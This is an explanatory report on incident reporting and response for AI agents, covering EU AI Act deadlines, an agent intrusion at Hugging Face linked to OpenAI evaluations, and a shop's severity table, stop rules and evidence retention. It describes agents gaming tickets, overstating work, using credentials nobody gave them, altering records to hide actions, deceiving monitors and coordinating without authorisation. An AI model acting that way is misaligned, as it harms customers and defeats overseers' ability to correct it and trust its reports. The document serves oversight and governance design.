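Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most advanced models, to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm and run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

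| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Hugging Face intrusion fits the five-day category much better than anything in California's list. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. It is less clear whether the duty covers an internal research model that no customer can use. The code applies to a model's whole life, including development before release, but its post-market monitoring begins only once the model is on the market.

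The code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Deception alone does not have to be reported, so a model that deceives its monitors but does no damage would at most be a near miss. Developers must also address the risk of loss of control, but the reporting deadlines for it still depend on harm. Sycophancy could require a report in an extreme case, because serious harm to health includes serious harm to mental health. For example, developers might have to report a chatbot that reinforced a user's delusions until she became dangerously ill.

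The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act separately requires providers of AI systems in high-risk uses, such as employment, to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident. That link could be difficult to establish for sycophancy, since the user might have made the same bad decision without the AI's agreement. The duty will probably have little effect for now because of the postponement to December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for some systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

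Agents overstate their work so often that if the law required a report of every deception, regulators would receive far more reports than they could read. Individual reports make sense for serious cases, such as a model that deceives its developer's monitors or attacks an outsider, even if nobody is hurt. For the rest, developers could report rates of gaming and false claims every quarter, as they already do with summaries of catastrophic risk in California.

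### What counts as an alignment incident

Most failures at the shop will never reach a regulator, so the shop needs its own definition of an incident. The US agencies' definition of a "control incident" is a good start, but it covers only significant actions beyond the operator's limits, and a sycophantic answer may involve no action at all. The shop could count any AI behaviour that departs from what the shop intended and harms, or could harm, a customer, the business or an outsider, even if there was no intruder or leak.

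Such a broad definition works only if the response depends on severity.

| Severity | Example | First step | Who may take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A reviewer finds one gamed refund | Record it and look for others like it | The reviewer |
| Medium | The agent fails the opinion test, or a sample suggests that it games more than 1% of tickets | Have the agent draft replies for staff to send | The support manager |
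| High | The agent uses credentials that nobody gave it, or changes a record to hide what it did | Revoke the agent's token and stop it | Anyone on call |

OpenAI is developing a scale for much more dangerous agents. Its triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and breaches of a third party's security controls. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that such behaviour doesn't always fit existing safety or security categories. Its new plan will therefore specify which teams must take part in a response and who may make each major decision.

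The shop's security team should run the response, because it has people on call who can revoke a token at night. But a security analyst may close the case once she has ruled out an intruder, so someone who understands the agent's task should have to agree before she closes it.

### Who may stop the agent

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Staff can also end the experiment themselves. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

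The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July, when responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the evaluation. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff had then taken another 30 minutes to decide, the pause would have come within an hour of the alert, more than an hour and a half before the theft of the 956 secrets in OpenAI's timeline. However, OpenAI describes the rule as part of its reasoning monitoring, and this alert came from a security tool, so the rule should cover alerts from both.

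"False alert" also needs a clear definition. In June, responders confirmed that the port sweep was real but decided the test could continue. If staff are allowed to call an alert false because the behaviour seems normal for a hacking test, the same mistake could happen again. A stricter rule would count an alert as false only if the event didn't happen or somebody approved it beforehand.

The shop should apply the same rule to the high-severity cases in its table. Stopping the agent for an evening slows replies, but that matters little if the agent may be using stolen credentials.

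Restarting should be a separate decision. OpenAI's plan lists approval to restore a system among the decisions that need a named owner. At the shop, that person should read the reviewers' findings on the agent's behaviour as well as the list of security repairs. If the agent exceeded its permissions because closing tickets raised its score, a new token will not solve the problem.

### What evidence to keep

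The EU code requires developers to prepare for incidents before they happen, because the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of one. Their reports must eventually include the chain of events, the model's inputs and outputs, any safeguards that failed and a root cause analysis. Developers must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep the documentation for at least five years.

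The shop can keep less, and its routine transcripts can still expire after a few weeks. When somebody declares an incident, though, the privacy team should exempt the relevant transcripts from deletion and set a new review date. The shop should also save the exact versions of the model, instructions and memory, the agent's permissions, and the pages the agent read. It should keep these in the same file as logs from the payment company and other systems that the agent can't change.

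Investigators of a break-in mainly need to know what happened, but after an alignment failure they also need to know what the agent would have done if one thing had been different. Suppose the agent told a customer that she had paid once when her account showed two charges. Staff could rerun the agent 50 times from just before that reply, then 50 more times with the score for closed tickets removed from its instructions. If the false answer becomes much rarer, the score probably contributed to it. If the false answer is just as common, the agent may be misreading the page, or it may have learned in training to close tickets whatever its instructions say. Staff can run this comparison only if they saved all the input the agent had before the reply and the supplier still offers the same model.
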